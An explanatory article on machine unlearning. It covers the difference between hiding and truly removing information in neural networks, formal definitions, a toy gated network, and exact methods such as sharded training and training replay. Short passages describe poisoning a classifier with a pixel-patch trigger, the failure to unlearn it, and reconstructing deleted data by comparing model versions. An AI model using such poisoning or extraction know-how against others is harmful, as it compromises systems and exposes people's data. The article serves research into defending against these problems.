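# Machine unlearning and why it often hides information in neural networks instead of removing it

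## What machine unlearning is asked to do

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained neural network so that it no longer contains certain data, knowledge or abilities. The target may be a single patient's record, the text of a whole series of novels, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Training a new network without the targeted material works, but it is far too expensive for a large model, so most of the field looks for cheaper ways to change the existing one. These changes may remove the information or only stop the network from revealing it, and the two can look the same to someone who sees only the network's outputs.

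Deleting a user's original data does not accomplish much. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) points out that companies have usually already built predictive models from it. Those models keep the data's influence after the record is gone, and outsiders can sometimes extract facts about individual training examples from them.

### How a network holds what it has learned

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the new list to the next layer. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the intermediate lists, called activations, change with every input. So whatever a network has learned is stored in its weights, and its activations reflect a particular fact only while some input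 brings it up. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the right one for each training example. A language model's loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new batches of examples for a very large number of steps. Fine-tuning continues this process on a network that has already been trained, usually with a much smaller dataset. Many unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning with a different loss.

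*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a gradual accumulation of the examples' influence in the weights. This is why nobody can simply cut an example out. Each step changes a great many weights, and every later step starts from those changed weights, so the network has no separate entry for a given patient.

### The forget set and the retrained reference

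The forget set contains the training examples, or examples of a topic, whose influence should be removed from the model. The retain set is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. For a plain deletion request, this is the rest of the training data. Utility is the model's performance on everything it was not meant to forget. Unlearning has to take utility into account, because otherwise overwriting all the weights with random numbers would satisfy any deletion request.

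The forget set and the retain set can be hard to separate. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for unlearning in language models, uses the Harry Potter novels as one forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as its retain set. A successful method must remove the books but keep general knowledge about them. The sets are easier to separate in the other case, which divides news articles between them at random.

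A model trained from scratch without the forget set cannot have learned anything from it, so researchers use this retrained model as the standard of success. Exact unlearning is any procedure guaranteed by design to produce what such retraining would have produced. Approximate unlearning modifies the existing model, using less computation, and aims to come close to that result. The time saved is large even for a small image classifier. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, retraining one took about 43 minutes, while approximate methods took between about eight seconds and a little over three minutes.

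Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller, without regard to what those weights encode. Ordinary fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour but often damages unrelated abilities. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) distinguish unlearning from both techniques because it is meant to be selective, removing one thing and leaving the rest.

### From deleted records to a formal definition

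The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* called for systems that could forget data together with everything derived from it. Privacy was one motive. Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* connects their work with a 2014 ruling by the European Union's top court that people have a right to control what appears when someone searches for their name. The right to erasure in the European data protection law that followed became the usual justification for research on unlearning.

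Cao and Yang had other reasons for wanting unlearning too. An attacker who adds false examples to a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware, and the detector is only safe again once it has unlearned them. In a more everyday case, a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he had deleted the search.

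Their method suits learning algorithms that use the training data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The removal is complete, because subtracting a term from a sum leaves nothing of it behind. The training of a deep network does not reduce to a few fixed sums, because each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on all the examples that came before.

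Training a network is also partly random. Two runs on the same data start from different weights and process the examples in a different order, so they produce slightly different networks. Retraining without a record could therefore produce any of a range of models, some more likely than others. Ginart, Guan and colleagues addressed this problem in *Making AI Forget You* (2019), after one of them received an email from UK Biobank, a medical research collection with half a million participants, saying that some participants had withdrawn their data. Under their definition, a deletion procedure succeeds if its results have exactly the same probability distribution as the results of retraining without the record. They met this standard for a simple clustering algorithm, with deletion on average more than a hundred times faster than retraining, but not for neural networks.

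They also suggested a looser, approximate version, which Neel and colleagues then developed. It borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate it for the weights of a model. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set and D∖S for what remains. Let A be the training algorithm, so that A(D∖S) is the retrained reference, and let U be the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set S within it and every set R of possible models,

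Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

This means that every property of a model must be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. When both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. For example, suppose R contains every setting of the weights for which the model completes a private sentence, and retraining produces such a model by chance in 1 percent of runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning may produce one in at most about 1.2 percent of runs.

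R can be defined without reference to the network's outputs. It could contain all the weights from which some internal measurement recovers the sentence, or all the weights that regain it after a little further training. A network that stores the sentence but never outputs it would fail on such a set, so the definition, when stated for weights, rules out hiding the sentence as well as outputting it.

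The original version is narrower in two respects. Neel and colleagues proved their results for convex models, whose loss has a single valley, unlike the loss of deep networks. Their basic guarantee also covers only the models that the operator publishes. The operator may keep a secret copy that does not meet the guarantee, and Neel and colleagues call a procedure "perfect" only if it needs no such copy. For deep networks the definition is mostly an ideal, although some methods can be proved to meet it by splitting up the training data or adding noise. Checking it by experiment is laborious, since an evaluator has to compare two distributions and so needs many retrained models.

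### Why a retrained model may still know the answer

To meet the definition, an unlearned model often has to perform well on the forget set, because it is compared with a model retrained without those examples. The retrained model can often get them right because it was trained on similar ones.

Bai and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, after leaving out a random tenth of the training images. It correctly labelled 94.57 percent of the left-out images, 94.25 percent of the test images, and 100 percent of the images it had trained on. When they left out half the training images, the scores were 91.07 percent on the left-out half and 90.70 percent on the test images. On a harder set with 200 classes, they were 59.42 and 59.90 percent. In each case, the classifier did about as well on the left-out images as on the test images, because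 retraining without images can only make them like any others the model hasn't seen. An unlearning method that drove accuracy on them to zero would move the model away from the retrained model, which is the reference, and would reveal which images someone wanted removed.

Text models show a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues asked their models questions about the forget set and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct wording. The model trained on the news articles scored 63.9, and the reference model, which had not been trained on them, scored 33.1. For the Harry Potter novels, the scores were 59.4 and 28.9. Both reference models were built from base models that had never seen the forgotten text, so their points cannot come from it. Some points are probably partial credit for shared words and some are good guesses, and the fan encyclopedia presumably supplied a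 few answers about the novels.

This can be made precise with the memorization score, a measure by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman that Triantafillou and colleagues use. An example's score is the probability that a model trained with it predicts its given label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Retraining without the example removes only this difference. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score, because no model would call it a chair without having seen that label. A typical, correctly labelled photograph of a cat has a score near zero.

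### Untraining and unlearning

That outcome is the right one for a deletion request from one person. A hospital's model, for example, should lose what it learned from a patient's record and still recognise the disease. But after language models came into wide use, researchers applied the term "unlearning" and many of the same methods to requests to remove copyrighted books, artistic styles, toxic language, hidden triggers planted by attackers, and knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These requests often don't name any training examples. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) observes that a fact or a capability may come from records that nobody can identify.

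Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field uses one name for two different problems. They draw on a distinction from learning theory between training, which reduces a model's error on a finite set of examples, and learning, which reduces its error on the whole population those examples came from. Untraining, as they call it, undoes training, and its target is the model retrained without the forget set, as in the (ε, δ) definition. They reserve "unlearning" for undoing learning. In that case the forget set is only a sample of some concept or behaviour, and the target is a model that never trained on any example of that concept, including examples outside the forget set. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) also criticises how the term is used, and separates deleting a defined dataset from controlling behaviour.

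A dataset of simple shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The original model predicts every shape correctly, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because several other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and still predicts the other shapes correctly.

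The effect of untraining depends on the examples. If training on them didn't change the model's predictions on those examples or any others, untraining should leave the model unchanged. If the model memorized the examples but learned little else from them, it loses only those examples. If they also improved its predictions on other data, those predictions get worse too. Untraining and removing a concept are the same goal when the forget set contains every training example of that concept.

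The difference matters most for safety. Suppose a developer lists a thousand documents about a dangerous technique and untrains them perfectly, while thousands of similar documents stay in the training data. The model may be as capable as before, yet it could pass a membership inference test, in which an evaluator tries to tell from the model's behaviour whether given examples were in its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore consider that test the wrong one here.

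Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured what happens when the forget set is incomplete. They corrupted part of the training data of several image classifiers. In one version, they added a small patch of white pixels to images and gave those images a false label, so the model learned to misclassify any image with the patch. In another, they swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each unlearning method between 10 and 100 percent of the corrupted images as its forget set. Even when corrupted images made up only 1 percent of the training data, retraining without 80 percent of them failed to remove the harm, because the remaining fifth was enough to teach the pattern again. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore rejects the retrained model as a gold standard in such cases.

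One method in the comparison, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the effect of the white patch when given only 10 percent of the corrupted images. But it also noticeably lowered the model's general accuracy, and it failed completely with the swapped labels. Unlearning can therefore extend beyond the examples a method is given, but in this experiment it did not do so reliably.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge a harder problem with the second goal. A handful of examples does not determine which concept they represent, and in practice nobody can list every training example of a behaviour. For a very general ability, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out, so their definition excludes such abilities. The problem is more basic with large language models, because researchers usually work on a model that somebody else trained, on data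 they do not control, and their forget set may not even be part of that data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the forget set into their models themselves, which gave them a reference to compare with. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model has no such reference and has to judge by the model itself. The easiest check is whether it still gives the unwanted answers, but Xu and colleagues warn that a refusal alone does not establish removal.

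## The difference between hiding information and removing it

A classifier of handwritten digits normally gives ten scores, one for each digit. Suppose its operator tries to make it forget the digit 9 by deleting the score for 9. The classifier now assigns every image of a 9 to one of the other digits, more or less at random. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto use this case in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) to ask whether the classifier has forgotten anything. Only the last step has changed, so any weights in the earlier layers that detected the shape of a 9 are still there.

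This is suppression: the model stops expressing the target information, but its weights still hold it in recoverable form. Removal means that the weights no longer carry the information, so the model would have to learn it anew. The difference lies in the structural information, which is the arrangement of weights and internal features that encodes the target knowledge, as distinct from the answers the network produces. Deleting the score for 9 changes the answers and leaves nearly all of the structural information in place. (The word has another use in this field. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, use "structural removal" for exact unlearning.)

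Some kinds of suppression depend on keeping the information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman.

Researchers have proposed three criteria for when information is really gone, and a network can meet one of them while failing another.

### Matching the retrained reference

The (ε, δ) definition rules out hidden traces of the data listed for removal in the weights, but a model can still learn similar content from other data. For example, developers trained the image generator CommonCanvas without unlicensed copyrighted images, so Mickey Mouse appeared in its training data only in people's personal photographs. According to Bogen and colleagues, it can still produce images of him.

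Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights of a finished network cannot prove that it meets the criterion. A training step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. This allowed them to forge training records by replacing the batches that contained an unwanted example with batches that did not, while arriving at almost the same weights. The same network can therefore result from training with or without the example. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that an operator can prove to an auditor only that he ran a suitable one.

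Thudi and colleagues argue that this refutes definitions of unlearning based on weights in general. It seems to be a weaker objection to the (ε, δ) version, which compares how probable each network is, not just whether it is possible. But it means that nobody can tell whether a network has unlearned something by inspecting a single set of weights.

### No information about the answer

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a question instead of a set of training examples: was the World Health Organization (WHO) founded in 1948 or 1949? The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world where the WHO was founded in 1949 and the training texts gave that year. Someone trains one network in that world and another in ours, then applies the same unlearning procedure to both. If the procedure removes the answer, the two networks may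 still differ because training is partly random, but they should not differ predictably because of the year.

To state this formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. All three are random variables, since the answer could have been otherwise and the weights depend on it. The procedure has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

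Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. Suppose a network stores the year but refuses every question about the WHO. Its replies reveal nothing about the year, but someone who could decode the weights would have no uncertainty left, so the mutual information between the weights and Y is one bit.

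Low accuracy does not guarantee low mutual information. This question has only two possible years as answers, so a network that always picks the wrong one scores zero, but its replies still reveal the right one. Golatkar and colleagues warn of a similar "Streisand effect", in which a clumsy attempt at forgetting makes the forgotten example more noticeable.

They also prove a limit on how much information about the forget set any method can extract from the weights. The limit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the unlearned weights and the distribution of weights from a procedure that never used the forget set, such as retraining. This divergence is an average log-ratio of probabilities, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Exact unlearning makes them identical, so it leaves no information about an answer that only the forget set could have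 supplied. For (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 0, the divergence is at most ε nats, or about 1.44ε bits. With ε = 0.1, the weights can therefore hold at most about 0.14 bits of the one-bit answer about the WHO.

Zero mutual information does not imply that a model matches the retrained reference. Setting every weight to zero, for example, brings the mutual information to zero but produces a model nothing like the reference.

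### Facts that other knowledge gives away

Deeb and Roger apply their definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. A network that knows what the WHO is would favour the twentieth century for its founding, even if it had never seen the date. If the date were different, much of the other training text would be different too, so even the retrained reference network carries information about it. Removing all of that information would mean erasing a good deal of general history as well.

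Sometimes an unlearned fact can be inferred from a few specific facts that remain in the model. In one example from the 2025 study *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a language model was made to unlearn that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model's uncertainty about this, measured as entropy, rose from 0.252 to 1.127. But the model largely retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. A second language model, acting as a judge, could infer the unlearned fact from those two.

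*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls such unlearning superficial. Its stricter standard, deep unlearning, requires that no set of logical rules can derive the target from the remaining facts, preferably while losing as few other facts as possible. For ordinary knowledge, it is hard to say how far this should go. *Position* asks whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

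One solution, used by Golatkar and colleagues, is to count only the information that the weights add to the retained data. If a dataset consists of faces, anyone can infer that the forgotten faces probably had two eyes, and an unlearning method shouldn't be expected to remove that information. Under this criterion, a network retrained without the forgotten data passes, but the test is also weaker. If the retained data completely determine an answer, the weights can't add any information about it, so a network that merely hides the answer also passes. The criterion is therefore most informative for arbitrary facts such as exact dates, and of little use for a dangerous technique that a reader could work out from ordinary textbooks.

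### No trace in any layer

Researchers can also look for remaining information in a network's activations. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that have to forget a whole class, such as birds. It counts the class as deleted only if no layer contains features that respond to birds and little else. If such features remain in the middle layers and the network only masks them at the output, the paper calls the result suppression.

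This criterion can conflict with the retraining criterion. In the experiments, even a network retrained without birds still had usable bird features. They came from a much larger image collection that the starting network had already been trained on, so the retraining was still faultless with respect to the later dataset.

A mathematical result in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026; a different paper from the 2025 one) shows that a language model's hidden activations can change without affecting its output. The paper considers the model's last hidden state R, the list of activations from which the final layer computes a score for every possible next token. The model then turns these scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving R in a certain direction raises every score equally, the output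 probabilities do not change.

Let κ be the largest departure from such an equal rise, and let m be the average position of R along this direction for a given answer Y. Write N for the entropy power of m, a measure of how widely it varies between answers, and τ² for the variance of the random noise around it. If the noise is Gaussian and independent of the answer and the text so far, C, then for the next token Z

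I(Y; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(Y; Z | C) ≤ κ² · Var(m)

The final layer determines κ, and the layers before it determine N. Changing only the final layer can make κ zero, so that the output carries no information about the answer while the hidden state carries as much as before. If N is fifteen times τ², the hidden state still carries at least two bits. The theorem shows that a model can be in this condition, but not that any particular unlearning method puts it there.

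In practice, an evaluator can only look for traces of information with a particular tool. Triantafillou and colleagues note that some methods for erasing a concept guarantee only that a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers, can't detect it. Deeb and Roger object that probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, may miss a fact encoded in the weights if no test input brings it up.

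### A toy network with a gate

An invented network with three weights illustrates the difference. It stores two facts, A and B, in the weights vA and vB. A shared weight g, the gate, multiplies both, so the output is g·vA for question A and g·vB for question B. All three weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1, which counts as the right answer.

Suppression sets g = 0 and leaves vA = vB = 1, while removal sets vA = vB = 0 and leaves g = 1. Both outputs are 0 in either case, so no one can distinguish the two networks by querying them.

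We now train each network on fact A alone, with the loss ½(output − 1)² and a step size of 0.5. The error is e = g·vA − 1. The gradient is e·vA for the gate, e·g for vA and zero for vB, which isn't used to answer question A. Each step subtracts half the gradient from each weight.

In the suppressed network, the error is −1 at first. The gradient is −1 for the gate g and 0 for vA, so g rises to 0.5 and vA stays at 1. Both outputs are now 0.5. At the second step, the error is −0.5, and the gradients are −0.5 for g and −0.25 for vA, so g rises to 0.75 and vA to 1.125. The output for fact B is now 0.75 · 1 = 0.75, although the training never included B.

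In the network with removal, the error is also −1 at first, but the gradient is 0 for the gate g and −1 for vA. So vA rises to 0.5 and g stays at 1. At the second step, the error is −0.5, and the gradients are −0.25 for g and −0.5 for vA. So g rises to 1.125 and vA to 0.75. The output for fact B is then 1.125 · 0 = 0.

| Network | Step | g | vA | vB | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
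| Suppression | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 2 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Removal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | 2 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |

Fact A comes back equally fast in both networks, so its return doesn't show whether the information was hidden or removed. Only fact B distinguishes the two networks, and further training on A would not change this, because B levels off at about 0.84 in the suppressed network and stays at exactly 0 in the other.

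The mutual-information criterion leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the right answer to B could equally well have been −1, which the original network would have stored as vB = −1. After the same two steps on A, the suppressed network would then have returned −0.75. Those steps don't depend on B, so the sign can only have come from vB, which still holds the full bit of information about the answer. After removal, vB is 0 whichever answer was right.

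The criterion about layers is less decisive because the result depends on where the gate is. If the network multiplies by vB first and then by g, the middle layer still contains the answer, where an evaluator can find it. If the gate comes first, the suppressed network's activations are all zero, so it passes even though vB is intact in its weights. Both arrangements have the same outputs and training steps.

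If B returns, its answer was still stored, but B's failure to return would not show that the answer had been removed. If each fact had its own gate, training on A would open only A's gate, and B would stay at 0 with its answer still stored. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit of their experiment, in which they trained unlearned language models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy on others.

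### What the toy network leaves out

Real networks spread their knowledge over many shared weights and rarely have a clean gate or a separate store for each fact. If a retained fact C also depended on vB, setting vB to zero would destroy C too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation and may make the model less useful.

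Suppression is also less tidy, because many neurons inhibit the forgotten answers at once. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each neuron in a language model raised or lowered the probability of those answers. Common unlearning methods mostly strengthened the neurons that lowered it and did less to weaken those that raised it. The stored answers therefore largely survive, as they do when the gate is closed.

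Sharing weights also affects which facts an unlearning method damages. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact in a language model was connected to others. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more easily, with correlations of about 0.39 to 0.51. After a method that overrides the model's answers, the correlations were weaker but still positive. After a method that raises the loss on the forget set, they were negative, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. According to the paper, this is because such facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so the method changes those weights repeatedly.

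Shared weights can also bring a fact back without any gate. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) studied models that store a list of numbers for every person, place or other entity in a database and judge a fact by combining the lists of the entities it links. To forget a fact, an unlearning method shifts the lists of its two entities, which also makes the model worse at judging other true facts about them. Later training on true facts about those entities moves the lists back, and the forgotten fact returns.

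In such a model, some recovery is legitimate, because the remaining facts help to predict the missing one. Fazel and colleagues therefore give the retrained reference the same further training and subtract its improvement on the forgotten facts from the unlearned model's improvement. They count only the difference as a failure to forget. In the toy network, a reference that had never learned B would not improve on it after training on A, so the whole 0.75 would count.

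## Methods that guarantee removal by construction

To retrain a model from scratch, an operator deletes the forget set from the training data, resets the weights to new random values and runs the whole training again. Nothing from the old weights survives, so they can't carry hidden information into the new model. The result is the retrained reference itself, and this holds for any kind of model. The obstacle is the amount of computation, especially because deletion requests keep arriving and each one would require another full training run.

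Retraining also leaves copies of the old model intact, so an operator who wants the data gone has to destroy those as well. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructed deleted samples by comparing a language model from before the deletion with the one from after it. It recovered exact copies of 5 percent of the samples when the second model came from retraining, and 51 percent when it came from a common approximate method.

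### Training in shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training. This method reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting in advance how far an example's influence can spread.

The operator splits the training data at random into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no gradients, so an example affects only the model for its own shard. The operator also divides each shard into slices. Each model trains on the first slice of its shard, then on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. Before adding each new slice, the operator saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. To classify an image, the system collects a predicted label from each model and outputs the most common one.

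To delete an example, the operator finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint from just before that slice, and repeats the rest of that shard's training without the example. The models trained on other shards stay as they are. This is exact unlearning, because the checkpoint was saved before the example was first used and the other models were never trained on it. The voting rule must not be fitted to the training data, or it would need unlearning too.

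Suppose there are 100,000 training examples in 20 shards of 5,000. Deleting one example means retraining one model on 4,999 examples, which takes about 5 percent of the work of full retraining. Slicing reduces this work by at most a factor of 1.5 on average, because every deletion requires repeating the last stages of training, which use almost the whole shard. With 50 slices, an average deletion requires about 67 percent of a shard's training, or 3.4 percent of full retraining.

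The saving shrinks quickly when the operator collects several requests and they fall in different shards. With S shards and K random deletions, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. For N training examples, the expected number to retrain on is therefore

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

For 20 shards without slicing, this gives the following costs:

| Deletions in the batch | Share of full retraining | Speed-up |
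|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20× |
| 8 | 34% | 3.0× |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6× |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05× |

If all 60 deletions fell in the same shard, the cost would still be about 5 percent.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, eight deletions were 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers, 18 deletions were 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster. The share of photographs whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses also fell by 19 percentage points, because each model had seen too few pictures of each class. Starting all the models from a network already trained on public images recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the guarantee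 then doesn't cover those public images.

Proponents of sharded training argue that real deletion requests are rare enough for the method to be worthwhile, citing an estimate of around one per million examples. An operator who can predict who will ask could also group those people's data in a few small shards. But people whom a model treats unfairly may be more likely to ask, and grouping their data could make the model's predictions about them worse.

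According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee holds only when people's deletion requests do not depend on the models the operator has published. If people ask for deletion because of what a model revealed about them, the operator needs a modified version of the method that selects each shard independently of the others.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) considers the overhead of SISA prohibitive for language models. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a lower-overhead variant for fine-tuning. The operator leaves the base model unchanged, adds small trainable components to it, and stores and retrains only those components. Neither SISA nor this variant helps with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

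### Calculating where retraining would end

For some simple models, an operator can estimate the result of retraining without doing it. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) worked with linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the input's features. They used convex losses with a single lowest point, where training always ends, and removing an example moves that point slightly.

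At the lowest point w*, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If Δ is the gradient of the example to be removed, including its share of any penalty on large weights, the gradients of the others must add up to −Δ. Let H be the Hessian of the remaining loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. A Newton step moves the weights to where the remaining gradient would be zero if H stayed constant:

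w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

For example, take a model with a single weight w that has to fit the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(w − x)² for each number x. Training sets w to their mean, 3. To remove the 6, the operator computes the gradient of its loss at w = 3, which is −3. H is 2 because each remaining number contributes 1, so the new weight is 3 − 3/2 = 1.5. This is the mean of 1 and 2, exactly the weight that retraining would give.

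The step is exact here because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a common linear method for classification, the curvature varies, so the step is slightly off. The gradient that remains at w⁻ is called the gradient residual. Even a small residual can reveal that the removed example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a regression in which each example determines one weight, which would be zero without that example. If a method left the removed example's weight tiny but not zero, the model would be very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looked at the weight would know the example had been there.

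To mask the residual, the method adds a random term b·w to the loss during the original training, where w is the model's weights and b is a list of random numbers. This tilts the loss and moves its lowest point by an unknown amount. An observer then can't easily distinguish weights that slightly miss the lowest point under one tilt from weights exactly at the lowest point under another.

If b is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the method satisfies the (ε, δ) definition as long as the residuals of all deletions add up to no more than σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so σ must be at least 4.4 times the total residual. Once the total reaches this limit, the operator has to retrain. Unlike a refusal, the noise limits what anyone can learn from the weights themselves, as long as b stays secret.

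Removing data from a classifier of scene photographs took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to train it. An operator who accepted a fall in accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent could make more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. In a test on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped ones required the largest changes to the weights, because they had influenced the model more.

### Why the proof fails for deep networks

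The proof uses the gradient residual to measure how far the weights are from the retrained solution. That only works if the loss has a single minimum, and the loss of a deep network has many. Training on an example may have led the network toward one minimum early on, while retraining without it would have led to another. A Newton step might then reach the nearby minimum, where the residual is zero, and still leave the weights far from the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses. A proof for such losses might have to show that removing an example would not move the model out of its local minimum.

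The Hessian's size is another problem. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries, and the operator would also have to invert it.

Their workaround is to apply the method only to a linear layer on top of a deep network trained on public data, which nobody will ask to delete. If the deep network must be trained on private data, they use differential privacy so that no individual affects it much. On the house-number photographs with ε at about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2 percent accuracy, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7 percent.

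*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that certified methods typically rely on more than the gradients of the forget set, or on assumptions about the original training. Most practical methods for language models rely on neither, and their results depend on the path that training took.

### Replaying the training run

An operator who has recorded that path can repeat it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the further training of several language models in enough detail to rerun it without chosen examples.

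For every small batch, the system writes a 32-byte record containing the random seed, the learning rate (which sets the step size), the training step number, the batch's length, and markers and check codes. A separate list gives the examples' identifiers in order. The operator also needs checkpoints of the weights and of the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of past gradients. The software, processor type and number format must stay the same.

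After a deletion request, the system finds the first step that used a forgotten example and loads the latest checkpoint from before that step. It then builds a new data store without the forgotten examples and replays the rest of the training. It replaces each forgotten example with a zero-weight dummy so the batches keep their shape. The loss has to be a sum over the examples because removing an example from an average would give the remaining ones more weight.

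X compared the result with a separate run that gave the forgotten examples zero weight from the start. For Pythia 2.8B, a language model, all 2,775,208,960 parameters were identical, and so was the optimizer's state. The same was true of Llama 3.2 1B after the removal of 400 of the 4,000 examples in TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. But the two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison would have missed a bug in the shared part.

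In a smaller model, packing the same remaining examples into new batches produced different weights. The replay therefore reproduces only one of the possible retrained models, the one that keeps the original order and batches.

Exact deletion by replay can take almost as long as the original training. After a random 5 percent of the examples were removed, the replay for Pythia 2.8B took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The replay can skip only the part of training before the first forgotten example. If training uses m forgotten examples once each, at random points, that part averages 1/(m + 1) of the run, so the replay has to cover about m/(m + 1). This is half the run for one example, 95 percent for 20 and 99.5 percent for 203. Replay saves much more time when all the forgotten examples came late in training.

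The log is small, about 4 megabytes for Pythia 2.8B, but one checkpoint takes up 11 gigabytes. X started from finished base models, so the method can't remove anything those models had already learned. X also used a single processor for each run, so it did not show that the method works for the original training of a large model, which uses many processors at once.

Exact deletion also doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. On the TOFU questions about the forgotten examples, the distribution of the Llama model's scores barely changed. One possible reason is that this training had taught the model little about the authors in those examples, but X did not measure the model's knowledge beforehand and draws no conclusion.

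### Why neither weights nor logs are proof

All these guarantees depend on the operator following a procedure, and someone outside the company still has to check whether that happened. Examining the finished weights isn't enough, because Thudi and colleagues showed that training on different data can produce almost the same weights.

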